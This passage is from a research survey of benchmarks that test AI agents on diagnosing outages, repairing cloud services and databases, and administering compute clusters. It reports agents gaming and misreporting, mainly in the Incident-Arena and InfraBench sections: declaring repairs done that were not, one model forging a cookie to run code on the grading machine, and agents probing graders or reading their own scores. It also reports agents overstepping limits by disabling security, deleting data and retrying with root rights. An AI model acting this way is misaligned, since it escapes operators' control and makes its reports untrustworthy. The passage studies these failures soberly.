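Wang and colleagues also tested the harness's effect directly by running GLM-5.1 in five set-ups. On the train site, the model collected complete evidence in 38% of cases and found the cause in 55% when it ran in a simple loop that alternates reasoning with actions. In OpenAI's Codex harness, it collected complete evidence in 81% of cases and found the cause in 67%, but processed about 60% more text. On the shop, Codex raised accuracy from 81% to 86%.

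Specialised diagnosis agents don't necessarily do better than general ones. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes a harness that learns from its earlier investigations and ranks the true cause first in 59.0% of cases. The reported improvements imply that the general agent without this addition does so in about 36% of cases, and older specialised agents in about 15%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) likewise reports that simple harnesses diagnose better than hand-crafted agents. OpenRCA's low scores are therefore probably due as much to an outdated agent design as to the models.

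Counting mistakes doesn't show which ones cause failure, so Sebin and colleagues compared successful and failed runs among 310 ITBench investigations by three models. Repeating a step was mostly harmless. Kimi-K2 did it in more than 90% of its successful runs, and an engineer may also check the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering.

Poor checking was a stronger sign of failure, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, which often declared success without proof. This link is partly true by definition, because an agent that confirms a wrong diagnosis has checked it badly. The other two models had more basic problems. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 took an action that didn't match its reasoning, and in about a quarter it strayed from the task, often to debug its own scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of runs.

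Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it lets an agent finish. A cleared alert can be misleading, as the email repair in the original ITBench showed, so checking the suspected cause would be better. Some evidence supports targeted fixes of this kind. *Beyond Fault Localization* describes DiagGuard, a prototype designed to address common diagnostic mistakes. It improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 configurations tested on two other benchmarks.

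### Would a live system help?

These tests may underrate agents that could experiment on a running system. In the booking example, an agent with enough access could stop the reminder program and see whether the website recovered. A recording would show the result only if somebody had stopped the program during the incident.

Recordings can also leave out evidence. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that some OpenRCA cases contain too little information to identify a single cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) adds that OpenRCA provides no verified period of normal operation to compare with the failure. Cloud-OpsBench converts metrics into alerts, so its agents can't inspect the original readings. This may be one reason GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults on the train site but none of the hard ones, which are slowdowns that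 can leave every service looking healthy. The best model diagnosed only 29% of the hard faults.

But agents also fail when the evidence is available, and a live system wouldn't help those that stop before looking at it. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the saved replies contain every fact their evidence score requires, but in the shop cases GPT-5 stopped after an average of fewer than six of its 20 permitted steps. In OpenRCA, agents skipped relevant data in nearly two thirds of runs.

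Many organisations would also hesitate to let an agent experiment during an outage. Stopping the reminder program is fairly safe, but restarting the database to test a theory could make the failure worse. An agent with read-only access to a live system has much the same limits as one searching a good recording, although it can request new readings and watch the incident develop.

The fairest way to measure how much an agent is handicapped by working from recorded data would be to give it the same faults live and recorded, which none of these studies did. The difference would probably be small for a wrong port or a missing label, which an agent can find by reading the configuration. It could be much larger for slowdowns, where an agent with live access could time a few test requests between services and might find a cause that the saved alerts don't show.

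## Repairing live cloud services

After tracing the clinics' outage to the reminder program, an agent still has to get the website working again. In the strictest live test of such repairs, the best agents succeed in roughly 60% of attempts. Many of the failures come after the agent has found the cause and made all the right changes.

### From a cause to a repair

At 10:10 the agent has several ways to free up the database. A restart would close all 100 connections, but the reminder program used them up in about six minutes the first time and would soon do so again. Raising the limit to 200 would delay that a little longer. Rolling the reminder program back to its old version would stop the leak.

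Even the rollback can go wrong. Reminders have piled up since 10:02, and if the old version sends them all at once, it may overload the database again. Some patients may get the same reminder twice, because the program sent the message but couldn't record that it had. If the agent changes only the running copy of the program, and not the configuration that Kubernetes uses to start new copies, the leak will return at the next restart. If the agent also raises the connection limit as a precaution, the database may run short of memory.

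A repair has to restore service under normal traffic, survive a restart, leave the data intact and change only what the agent has permission to change.

### Diagnosis and repair scored separately

SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems and scores diagnosis and repair separately. The agent submits a diagnosis and then attempts the repair without learning whether the diagnosis was right. The faults range from wrong application settings and code bugs to failing operating-system calls and damaged disk sectors. In some runs, the test software also starts two short disturbances unrelated to the fault every five minutes, such as a container that crashes and recovers by itself.

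Stratus, in the table below, is a research agent built for incidents.

| Configuration | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus + Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus + Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Stratus + Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |
| Stratus + Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code + Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
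| Claude Code + Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex + GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Codex + GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |

In six of the eight rows, agents repaired more incidents than they diagnosed. Without noise, Claude Code's repairs succeeded 83.6% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 54.1% of the time after a wrong one. Its overall repair rate is the weighted sum

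$$0.726 \times 0.836 + 0.274 \times 0.541 \approx 0.61 + 0.15 = 0.76.$$

About a fifth of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the figure is about 30%.

Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work. In other runs it noticed that the failure was continuing, formed a new theory and tried again. Stratus can undo a failed change before the next attempt. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.9 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one. Repeated attempts raise the score, but in a company each wrong attempt changes a system that customers are using.

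The command that restarts a deployed program accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made. Clark and colleagues report that a loop of restarts could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, where a repair passes if it clears the alert. SREGym's check is stricter, but Fu and colleagues point out that its documentation doesn't describe a fixed observation period after the repair, so a repair that fails ten minutes later might still pass.

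Noise lowered every configuration's diagnosis rate but had little effect on repairs, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they saw. In one problem, a shop's front end was missing a setting. Stratus never checked the front end and instead raised the memory limit of an unrelated program.

Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that AIOpsLab and ITBench lack, and these were harder. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 38.5% of them correctly and Codex 25.6%. Some of the thirteen are metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone. In one, Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application to give up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times. With 3,000 requests arriving per second, a short burst of processor load makes requests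 time out, and traffic from the retries then keeps the system overloaded.

In problems like this, agents usually found the faulty setting, but none connected it to the limit on computing resources that had made the system vulnerable. They still repaired some of these failures by correcting the setting and restarting the programs, which cleared the excess traffic but may leave the system exposed to the next burst. Claude Code repaired 74.4% of the thirteen new problems without noise, almost twice as many as it diagnosed.

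### Restoring service safely

Incident-Arena is stricter about what counts as a repair. An attempt must pass both an outcome gate, which checks that the service has recovered, and a safety gate, which checks that the repair lasts, the data is sound and the agent made only permitted changes. Fu and colleagues ran ten models, each at several levels of reasoning effort, on 20 tasks for a total of 3,000 attempts. The average attempt took 41 turns and 2.8 million tokens (word fragments).

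| | Passed safety gate | Failed safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed outcome gate** | 1,139 | 990 |
| **Failed outcome gate** | 246 | 625 |

Agents restored service in 71% of attempts, but only 38% of attempts both restored service and passed the safety gate. A company that monitored only its customers' error rate would have accepted 990 unsafe repairs, nearly half of all those that restored service.

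One of the chat tasks has two planted faults, one in the database connection pool and one in the channel membership check. All 150 attempts restored service, but only 15 passed the safety gate. The others probably failed because they left the connection pool too small, a common mistake across the benchmark that causes no trouble until traffic rises.

The next table shows each model's results averaged over all its effort settings. The OpenAI models ran in Codex, the Anthropic models and GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, and the other two in their developers' own harnesses. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate.

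| Model | Pass rate | Three passes in a row | Cost per attempt | Cost per safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | $3.28 | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | $2.00 | $3.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | $3.99 | $9.10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | $0.81 | $2.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | $2.51 | $6.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | $2.30 | $6.40 |
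| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% | $1.97 | $6.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 9.1% | $1.14 | $4.10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% | $6.27 | $23.80 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% | $1.49 | $5.80 |

Because the test has only 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 95% interval is wide (43% to 74%) and overlaps heavily with Opus 5.5's, so the results don't show which model is better. Fu and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for Astra's best effort setting. The abstract implies about 64%, the conclusion gives 65%, and a chart of results shows 60%.

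Astra passes three times in a row 41% of the time. If it had a 59% chance on every task, that figure would be only about 21% ($0.59^3$). It is higher because Astra handles some incidents reliably and others hardly ever. A company could delegate the kinds of incident Astra handles reliably and keep the rest, but those kinds differ between models. Astra never passed a task with three planted faults that slow down message sending and then storage, while Opus 5.5 passed it 87% of the time. On a task that pairs a code fault with a distraction, Astra passed 93% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 27%.

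The costs cover only the models' fees, not the rented machines. They are small compared with an engineer's wages or an hour of lost bookings. Like a best-of-N score, the last column assumes that failures are harmless and easy to spot. Three in five of GPT-6 Sol's attempts fail, and cleaning up after them could easily cost more than the model saves, even though it looks like the best value in the table.

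### Failing with the right fix in place

Fu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Their breakdown covers 1,948 failures, but the gate results and the pass rates both imply 1,861. The counts below are therefore approximate, though the difference of about 5% is too small to change the overall pattern. An attempt can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
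| The planted fault or the damage it caused was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent reached the time or step limit without declaring | 317 |

Agents often found the right changes but still failed the task. They made the first change from the task's reference solution (the known correct repair) after a median of 3.3 minutes, leaving most of the hour. Of the 2,967 attempts with a usable record of actions, 1,638 included every change in the reference solution, but only 966 of those (59%) passed. Attempts that missed at least one reference change passed 5.5% of the time, so other safe repairs exist but are rare.

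Of the 672 attempts that failed despite having every correct change in place, about half failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, the fix needed more time because a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way when the agent declared it was finished. More often, the fault had left damage that the reference changes didn't clear in that run, such as a backlog or duplicate records, and most of these systems didn't return to normal while the grader was monitoring them. In the clinic example, an agent would fail this way if it rolled back the reminder program and stopped while thousands of queued reminders were still overloading the database.

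In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by spoiling a repair that had worked. In 145 attempts, agents moved a recurring maintenance job to another unsafe time. In another 38, they corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

In 782 failures, the repair held when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. An agent is especially likely to miss this because everything it can measure at that moment looks fine. It can catch the problem by restarting the program, or waiting for the next trigger, and then measuring again.

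The clearest cases of agents stopping too early came from incidents with several causes. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents made only some of the reference changes in 595 attempts. Of those attempts, 15 passed, and in 549 the agent declared the repair complete. Fixing one of two faults usually improves the measurements, and an agent looking for a single cause may take the improvement as proof that the repair is complete.

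The timing statistics, however, seem to favor declaring the repair complete early. Among attempts with every correct change in place, agents that declared within two minutes of the last one passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that waited ten minutes or more. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because on eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and then leave a good fix alone.

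That advice is sensible, but the timing figures only weakly support it. Agents have good reason to stop when they see the service recover and to continue when they still see errors, so the slow group will contain more failed repairs even within a single task. The spoiled maintenance jobs and connection pools are better evidence because the harmful change was recorded in those cases.

### More reasoning and a higher bill

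Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it acts. Fu and colleagues compared five settings on eight models, with 480 attempts at each setting. From the lowest setting to the highest, the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost per attempt more than doubled, from $1.46 to $3.38. The 4.6-point gain in pass rate has a 95% interval of −4.8 to 13.8 points, so the true effect could well be zero. The highest setting was best for only three of the eight models.

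More reasoning raised the pass rate by 9.7 points on the twelve tasks with several faults and lowered it by 3.1 points on the eight with one. Fu and colleagues say that the gain doesn't grow with task complexity, but these figures make that less clear. The difference could be chance with so few tasks, though it would also make sense if extra reasoning helped agents look for a second cause. Extra reasoning seems less likely to help an agent that has made the right changes and needs to go back and measure the service.

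### False reports and an attack on the grader

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a false report of a repair could fool their verifier. They altered one task so that an outside program reintroduced the database fault about once a second, then ran one configuration on it 17 times. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 runs, and the verifier marked all 11 as failures. In each of those runs, the agent had tested the database by saving a record, which worked because the save fell in the short gap before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 repairs succeeded and all 17 reports were correct. The false reports were therefore careless rather than deceptive, but an engineer who relied on them would still have left the fault unrepaired.

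A more worrying incident happened during the benchmark's development. Fu and colleagues had left out part of the instructions for submitting an answer. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program, disguised it as ordinary data, forged a login cookie and sent the data to the grading machine, which ran the program. It had broken into another part of the cluster instead of completing the task. Better isolation closed this route, but many companies also have incomplete instructions and internal services that accept whatever they receive.

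It is hard to tell how common such behaviour was in the final 3,000 attempts, because the four models that judged the records for signs of cheating or shortcuts disagreed, and nobody has established which is most accurate. On the 2,272 attempts that all four scored, Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. Most of Astra's flags were for suspicious behaviour, and it found actual exploits in 3.2% of attempts.

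### The right cause and the wrong action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the step between diagnosis and repair, which is choosing a recovery plan. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents across six services and eight types of fault in a demonstration shop on Kubernetes. The model reads the evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes one recovery plan. A plan consists of an operation, a target and any details the operation needs, such as a new memory limit. It is valid only if it matches a plan that Qi and colleagues accept for that incident.

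Models from five families (Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM) were tested with retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even after identifying both the service and the type of fault, GLM, the best, produced invalid plans in 39.5% of cases, and MiniMax, the worst, in 62.0%.

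Much of this comes from failures in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, which accounted for 96 of the incidents. The models nearly always identified the affected service in these cases, but none of their plans was valid. Restarting the service, for example, doesn't repair the broken address lookup. On the other 206 incidents, GLM's plans were valid about 88% of the time and MiniMax's about 54%. Processor overload was easy, since adding copies of the program usually helps. Memory shortages were harder, with GLM proposing a valid plan for 65% of them and Qwen for 32%.

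Qi and colleagues compared the models with a fixed rule that receives the correct diagnosis and always prescribes the same operation for the same type of fault. The rule produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time. GLM did about as well when its diagnosis was right (60.5%), even though it had read thousands of lines of evidence about each incident.

Some of the rejected plans may have been better than their scores. About 30% of the invalid plans had a plausible operation but lacked something the format required. For DNS faults, the models often left out which dependency to repair, which a live agent might find by running another command. Qi and colleagues also ran Qwen's plans on a real cluster, and all 146 valid plans restored the service. But the researchers didn't count a recovery if their rules had rejected the plan, so the result can't show whether any rejected plans would have worked.

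Clark and colleagues raise the more basic objection that tools which create faults by disrupting a running system produce symptoms without a real defect, so the only true repair is to switch the tool off. R2Act creates its faults with such a tool, Chaos Mesh, which can, for instance, block address lookups. The objection applies most strongly to R2Act's DNS incidents, where the fault is a rule that Chaos Mesh imposed.

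In SREGym, repairs failed after a correct diagnosis 11% to 32% of the time without noise, far less often than in R2Act. The tests use different models and faults, but an obvious reason for the gap is that SREGym's agents can see whether a change worked and try another. R2Act more closely matches a company where the agent proposes one change and a person approves it. That person may see a correct explanation followed by the wrong command, and a convincing explanation makes the command harder to question.

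### Databases and the human score

Database repairs carry extra risk because a wrong change can destroy records that a restart can't restore. In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set 106 repair problems on running PostgreSQL databases with active workloads and thousands of measurements to search. They tested six foundation-model systems and two specialised database agents built on GPT-5.5 in a total of 848 automated runs, and compared them with human database administrators.

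| | Correct diagnosis | Restored or removed the fault | Did so safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average automated system | 32.7% | 19.6% | 12.4% |
| Best automated system | not given | not given | 17.9% |
| Human administrators | not given | not given | 93.4% |

The best system safely repaired about 19 of the 106 problems, and the human administrators about 99. Because people could solve most of the problems, the low score for agents doesn't mean that the problems were unfair or impossible. More than a third of the automated repairs that worked were unsafe, close to the proportion in Incident-Arena. Even on the easy problems, automated systems made a safe repair only 19.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% on the hard ones.

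The gap may have narrowed since Chen and colleagues ran their test in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 models, and in Incident-Arena GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Incident-Arena mostly tests other kinds of repair, so its results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would score on databases. *DiagDBench* (2026), a November benchmark that covers two database systems and draws some of its failures from real company records, also found persistent weaknesses in the agents it tested.

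## Running small compute clusters

InfraBench is the closest test of the work done by a team that runs its own machines. The best configuration completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Its weak areas included the Slurm scheduler and shared storage, which are both nearly essential to a university cluster. Fixing some faults also requires a person in the machine room.

### Work a cloud provider would otherwise do

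If one of the laboratory's twelve servers stops responding at two in the morning, the laboratory can't rent another, so an agent has to find out which part of the server has failed.

The agent can start with remote power control. Most servers contain a small separate computer with its own network connection, which keeps running when the operating system has crashed. This computer accepts commands in a standard called IPMI, so the agent can use it to read the server's temperatures and hardware errors and to turn the server off and on again. If the server starts but the other servers still can't reach it, its network card may have failed or lost its settings.

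A RAID array combines several disks so that the data survive if one fails. For storage that the whole cluster shares, a laboratory might use Ceph, which keeps copies of each piece of data on several machines and makes new copies when a disk is lost. Until Ceph finishes copying, a second failure is more dangerous than usual, and an agent that reboots another server could make the data unavailable to everyone.

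The GPU driver has to match the operating system, and a routine security update can leave the GPUs unusable until someone installs a matching driver. Slurm, the job scheduler, will also have stopped sending jobs to the missing server. According to the troubleshooting guide for Omnia, software for setting up clusters, the administrator should check and restart Slurm's program on that server, then tell Slurm to resume using it.

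A team can pay to avoid much of the work of running a cluster. AWS's *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Slurm* describes managed clusters where researchers still use Slurm, but AWS automatically detects and replaces faulty hardware.

### Bringing a GPU cluster into service

Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 383* (2024) how the AI company Together prepares a GPU cluster. Engineers install drivers for the GPUs and the fast network, add the libraries that let GPUs work together, configure Slurm and adjust hardware settings for speed. They then test the GPUs, the links between GPUs, the network and the storage, in that order. If these tests pass, they run sample model-building jobs like the customer's, then install monitoring software.

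A faulty GPU, a faulty link inside a machine, or a problem in the network between machines could each slow a training job, so testing for them in that order saves time. If every GPU and internal link has passed, a job that is slow only when it runs across two machines probably has a network problem. An agent could run most of these tests because they are commands that return numbers.

InfraBench includes one comparable job, building a Ceph storage cluster from scratch, and agents found it the hardest of the twelve tasks.

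### Twelve tasks with root access

Gao and colleagues run their tasks in containers, on virtual machines and on bare metal (physical servers that the agent controls directly). The agent usually has 30 minutes and root access, so it can change anything on the machine. The table gives average scores from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 15 configurations.

| Layer | Tasks | Average score per task |
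|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Switch a server back on through IPMI | 100% |
| Single machine | Restore a network card whose failure has split a database cluster | 100% |
| Distributed systems | Remove a dead database node; revive a hung one; repair corrupted copies of data; fix a slow disk array; restore degraded Ceph storage; build a Ceph cluster; repair a Slurm configuration | 32% to 83% |
| Applications | Recover a database from its log; correct drifted database connection settings; repair an identity mismatch | 35% to 89% |

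The October 2026 version covers 18 configurations, whose mean scores range from 45.5% to 89.2%. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 came first and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. The mean score gives more weight to checks that few agents passed, so an agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest might score 53% instead of 87.5%.

Fable 5 failed mostly on a few tasks. In the earlier version, Fable 5 got full marks on every attempt at eight tasks, but averaged 69% on building the Ceph cluster, 50% on the identity mismatch and 49% on Slurm. On the degraded Ceph storage, it and 11 other configurations repaired the visible faults but left in place a hidden setting that makes Ceph pause while rebuilding lost copies. An administrator might see a healthy cluster and not realise that the next disk failure would leave the data exposed for longer.

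Most of the agents were cheap to run. In the earlier version, three attempts at every task cost $53.50 with Fable 5, or about $1.50 per attempt. Grok 4.5 cost $15.50 and was nearly as reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a low price per token but cost about $194, because it kept issuing commands on tasks it never solved. One attempt ran to 1,630 steps and 60 million tokens.

Gao and colleagues also sorted the verifiers' checks by purpose. Agents passed 91.5% of the functional checks, which test the immediate repair, and 80.9% of the durability checks, which test whether the repair survives a restart. Agents passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which test whether the fault or the repair left anything behind.

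The figures for the three stages cover different sets of repairs. The cleanup checks come from only two tasks, Slurm and the identity mismatch, and both are among the hardest. In the earlier version, the Slurm task supplied 304 of the 338 cleanup results. The durability checks also came from two tasks, Slurm and the disk array. Some of the drop from 91.5% to 38.9% is therefore probably due to harder tasks rather than a general failure to clean up.

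### The Slurm setting that comes back

The Slurm task has three machines and a test workload of six jobs that start at the same time. The jobs fail because the configuration has drifted. One setting limits Slurm to two jobs. On the two compute machines, an override file from earlier maintenance also leaves Slurm's own program too few resources.

Raising the limit, deleting the override and restarting Slurm may well get the six jobs running, but the repair may not last. The cluster also uses Puppet, a tool that compares each machine with a stored description of its settings and reverses any differences. If the description still contains the bad settings, Puppet will restore them the next time it runs. Omnia's set-up software similarly overwrites manual edits to Slurm's main configuration file, so a lasting change has to go into the source that the software reads.

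The verifier therefore reruns the six jobs after rebooting the computing machines and again after forcing Puppet to run. It also checks the job limit on all three machines and looks for unused configuration files that the package installer left in Slurm's directory. None of the configurations tested in the earlier version removed all of those files or averaged more than 49% on the task.

An unused file does little harm, but the cleanup group also includes checks on whether the override is still starving Slurm's program of resources. Most administrators would call that an unfinished repair. Gao and colleagues sorted the checks by keywords in their names and acknowledge that the method is rough. One oversight can also count as several failures because the verifier inspects each machine separately. The 38.9% includes both untidiness and real faults, and it is unclear how much of each.

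### A working service and an open incident

The identity task comes from a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, software for sharing research data between institutions. A server that publishes data proves its identity with a cryptographic key, and a central registry records which key to trust. After staff rebuilt one of these servers, its new key didn't match the registry's record, and nobody could download anything.

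The agent has to make the registry trust the new key, restore the services that route requests and store temporary copies, and show that a user can download a complete file. The download must go through Pelican, since the verifier also checks for an ordinary file server set up as a workaround. Finally, the agent has to clear the marker staff use to see that an incident is open.

Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there without comparing the keys. Others corrected the key but made another machine unreachable. The best agents restored the whole service and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left the incident marker in place. One Grok 4.5 attempt closed the incident completely in the earlier version, but no configuration did so every time.

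The seriousness of leaving the marker depends on what the agent was told. Gao and colleagues describe such cleanup in one place as something the task asks for and in another as an implicit obligation. Ignoring a direct instruction would be a reliability problem. If the instructions didn't mention the marker, leaving it for a person to clear might be sensible, because it is part of the record of what happened. A team could probably get agents to clear the marker by adding a line to its runbook. The agents that trusted the word "approved" are more worrying, because they would have told the centre that the service was working when it wasn't.

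### What the flagged commands show

With root access, a single bad command can do serious damage, so Gao and colleagues had a language model review the agents' commands and flag dangerous ones. In the October version, it flagged only 27 of 16,511 commands, about 0.16%.

The percentage of commands flagged is still a poor guide to the risk of giving an agent root access. Many commands in a repair only read information, and one deletion among a thousand harmless queries can destroy all the data. The share of attempts with a dangerous command is more useful. In the earlier version, the review flagged 76 of 9,351 commands, and these occurred in 43 of 266 attempts, or 16%. The later count is lower even though it covers more commands, probably more because the review changed than because the agents became safer. Neither count ranks the commands by severity.

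The earlier version describes some of the incidents. While building the Ceph cluster, agents in five configurations worked around an installer bug by switching off a security system on every machine. This was harmless in a test, but on a shared university cluster it would remove a layer of protection for every user, even though the new storage would work normally. In the database recovery task, three DeepSeek attempts deleted the log they were supposed to recover. Another 17 flagged commands were attempts to inspect the grading system, and in one case the agent ran the grader and read its own score.

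A list of flagged commands can also miss harmful commands that look safe. In the same recovery task, a careful administrator would have copied the database files before opening the database, but agents in 13 of the 15 configurations opened it before copying its log. This made the database software clean up the log automatically, which destroyed the records the agents needed.

### What the twelve tasks leave out

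InfraBench has only one hardware task and one single-machine task, so the perfect scores on them are weak evidence about faulty memory, driver conflicts or other kinds of network failure. Nearly all tasks start with something broken and leave out much of an administrator's routine work, such as creating accounts, installing security updates and deciding how long a job may run. Tasks with a 30-minute limit also can't show whether an agent could maintain a cluster for months without small mistakes accumulating.

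None of the tasks requires anyone to open a server, and none uses a cloud provider's managed services. The scores therefore don't measure how well an agent would handle a managed database or a provider's own Kubernetes network. Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks that use managed services.

Outsiders can now check the tasks more easily. In July, Gao and colleagues' public dataset had five of the twelve tasks and lacked the software to run them. The October paper offers both the tasks and the software, but future models may train on the tasks.

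### Agents on scientific clusters

Most other research on agents and Slurm is about agents that use a cluster, not ones that administer it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured activity on a Harvard cluster with more than 1,740 machines over about four weeks in July 2026. People running coding agents were 19.5% of users but accounted for 55.8% of jobs. Some of that gap may exist because heavy users adopted agents first.

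AI agents that submit jobs to a cluster give administrators more to do. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, and asked the scheduler for information 3.18 times per job, compared with 1.87. They also searched shared storage much more often, which can slow it down for everyone. But they learned from some errors faster. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, while people did so 40% of the time.

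Zheng and colleagues also saw agents make files writable by every user, retry failed commands with administrator rights, and start a server that exposed the cluster to the internet without a password. When agents used a delete command that takes its folder name from a variable, the variable was empty 3.5% of the time, which points the deletion at the top of the file system. Linux normally refuses that exact command, and an ordinary user's permissions limit the damage from similar ones. But file permissions would not stop an agent with root access, even on colleagues' files.

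Some developers are trying to make agents behave better on shared clusters. *ASCEND* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a scientist's jobs and makes limited repairs when they fail, but a person must approve any resources beyond those the scientist first authorised. Some computing centres restrict agents on login nodes. *Diamond Agent* (2026) avoids these restrictions by running the agent elsewhere and resuming it when a job finishes.

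Administrators who change schedulers need to translate their job scripts. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) tested an agent based on Google's Gemini on this task at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, using the schedulers Slurm and Flux. The agent was highly accurate. Its most common mistake was in the options that tie a program to particular processor cores, and a job with that mistake may run without an error but more slowly than it should.

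The work closest to cluster administration comes from much larger clusters that train AI models. *SIGMA* (2025) describes agents that look for a machine behaving differently from its neighbours and from its own past. They isolate that machine and treat the diagnosis as confirmed if the training job recovers. In *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), the model only classifies the failure, and a fixed procedure can then test the part, isolate the machine, bring in a replacement and restart the job from its last saved point. *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, still relies on engineers to confirm the root cause, although early trials with agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes.

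These methods suit organisations with spare machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) argues that it is often better to remove a suspect machine quickly than to find the exact fault, because idle GPUs cost so much. A laboratory with twelve servers loses 8% of its capacity with each machine it removes and may have no replacement, so it needs the slower diagnosis that a large cluster can skip.

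### Faults that need hands

Google has automated much of the diagnosis of broken hardware while leaving the repair to people. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised model that reads a faulty machine's test results and the layout of its parts. The model estimates which of more than 100 replaceable parts has failed, and the system prescribes a repair. If the processor is suspect, a technician first removes and reconnects it, then replaces it, and finally replaces the motherboard. The machine goes through hours of testing after each repair, and expert technicians take over if it keeps failing.

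Google randomly assigned machines to this system or to its older hand-written rules. The new system cut the average repair time by 18.3% on machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs and by 16.1% on those with Google's TPU chips. The H100 result is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 33%. The share of cases diagnosed automatically rose from 83.1% to 93.9% on the H100 machines and from 72.9% to 82.8% on the TPU machines.

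A laboratory couldn't train such a model itself, because twelve servers don't fail often enough to provide the training data. Wen and colleagues cite failures every 15 to 18 minutes in clusters of 100,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, twelve servers with eight GPUs each would have a failure about every 11 to 13 days, and many of those failures wouldn't require a new part. A manufacturer might supply a trained model with its servers, or a general agent could work from the error logs and the service manual, but someone would still have to install any replacement parts.

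Robots may eventually take over some of that work in large data centres. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta is testing them on jobs that range from swapping cables to restarting servers. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* mentions up to 80% of the human workload in its headline, but that figure is one worker's fear, not a test result. A robot is easier to justify in a building with thousands of identical racks than in a back room with a single rack.

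## What organisations let agents do in production

Companies already let agents investigate live systems with little supervision, but in the five deployments below, a person usually approves each change. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google allow exceptions.

| Deployment | What it reads | What it may change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaunchDarkly's three agents | Alerts, logs, failed deployments | Code, as a proposed change | The engineer on call |
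| Claude at Anthropic | Metrics, logs, code, Kubernetes, incident chat | Code, as a proposed change; a separate agent adjusts feature flags | The engineer on call for code; nobody for each flag adjustment |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Logs, metrics, resource tags, code, tickets | Operations on a list that AWS maintains, with no deletions | An operator, every time |
| Azure SRE Agent | Azure resources, past incidents, the team's own documents | Whatever Azure's command line can do, within the agent's permissions | An administrator in Review mode; nobody in Autonomous mode |
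| Google's AI Operator | Alerts, logs, the state of running services, past incidents | Running services, through approved tools | An SRE for critical operations; nobody for minor incidents |

### Proposing a fix as code

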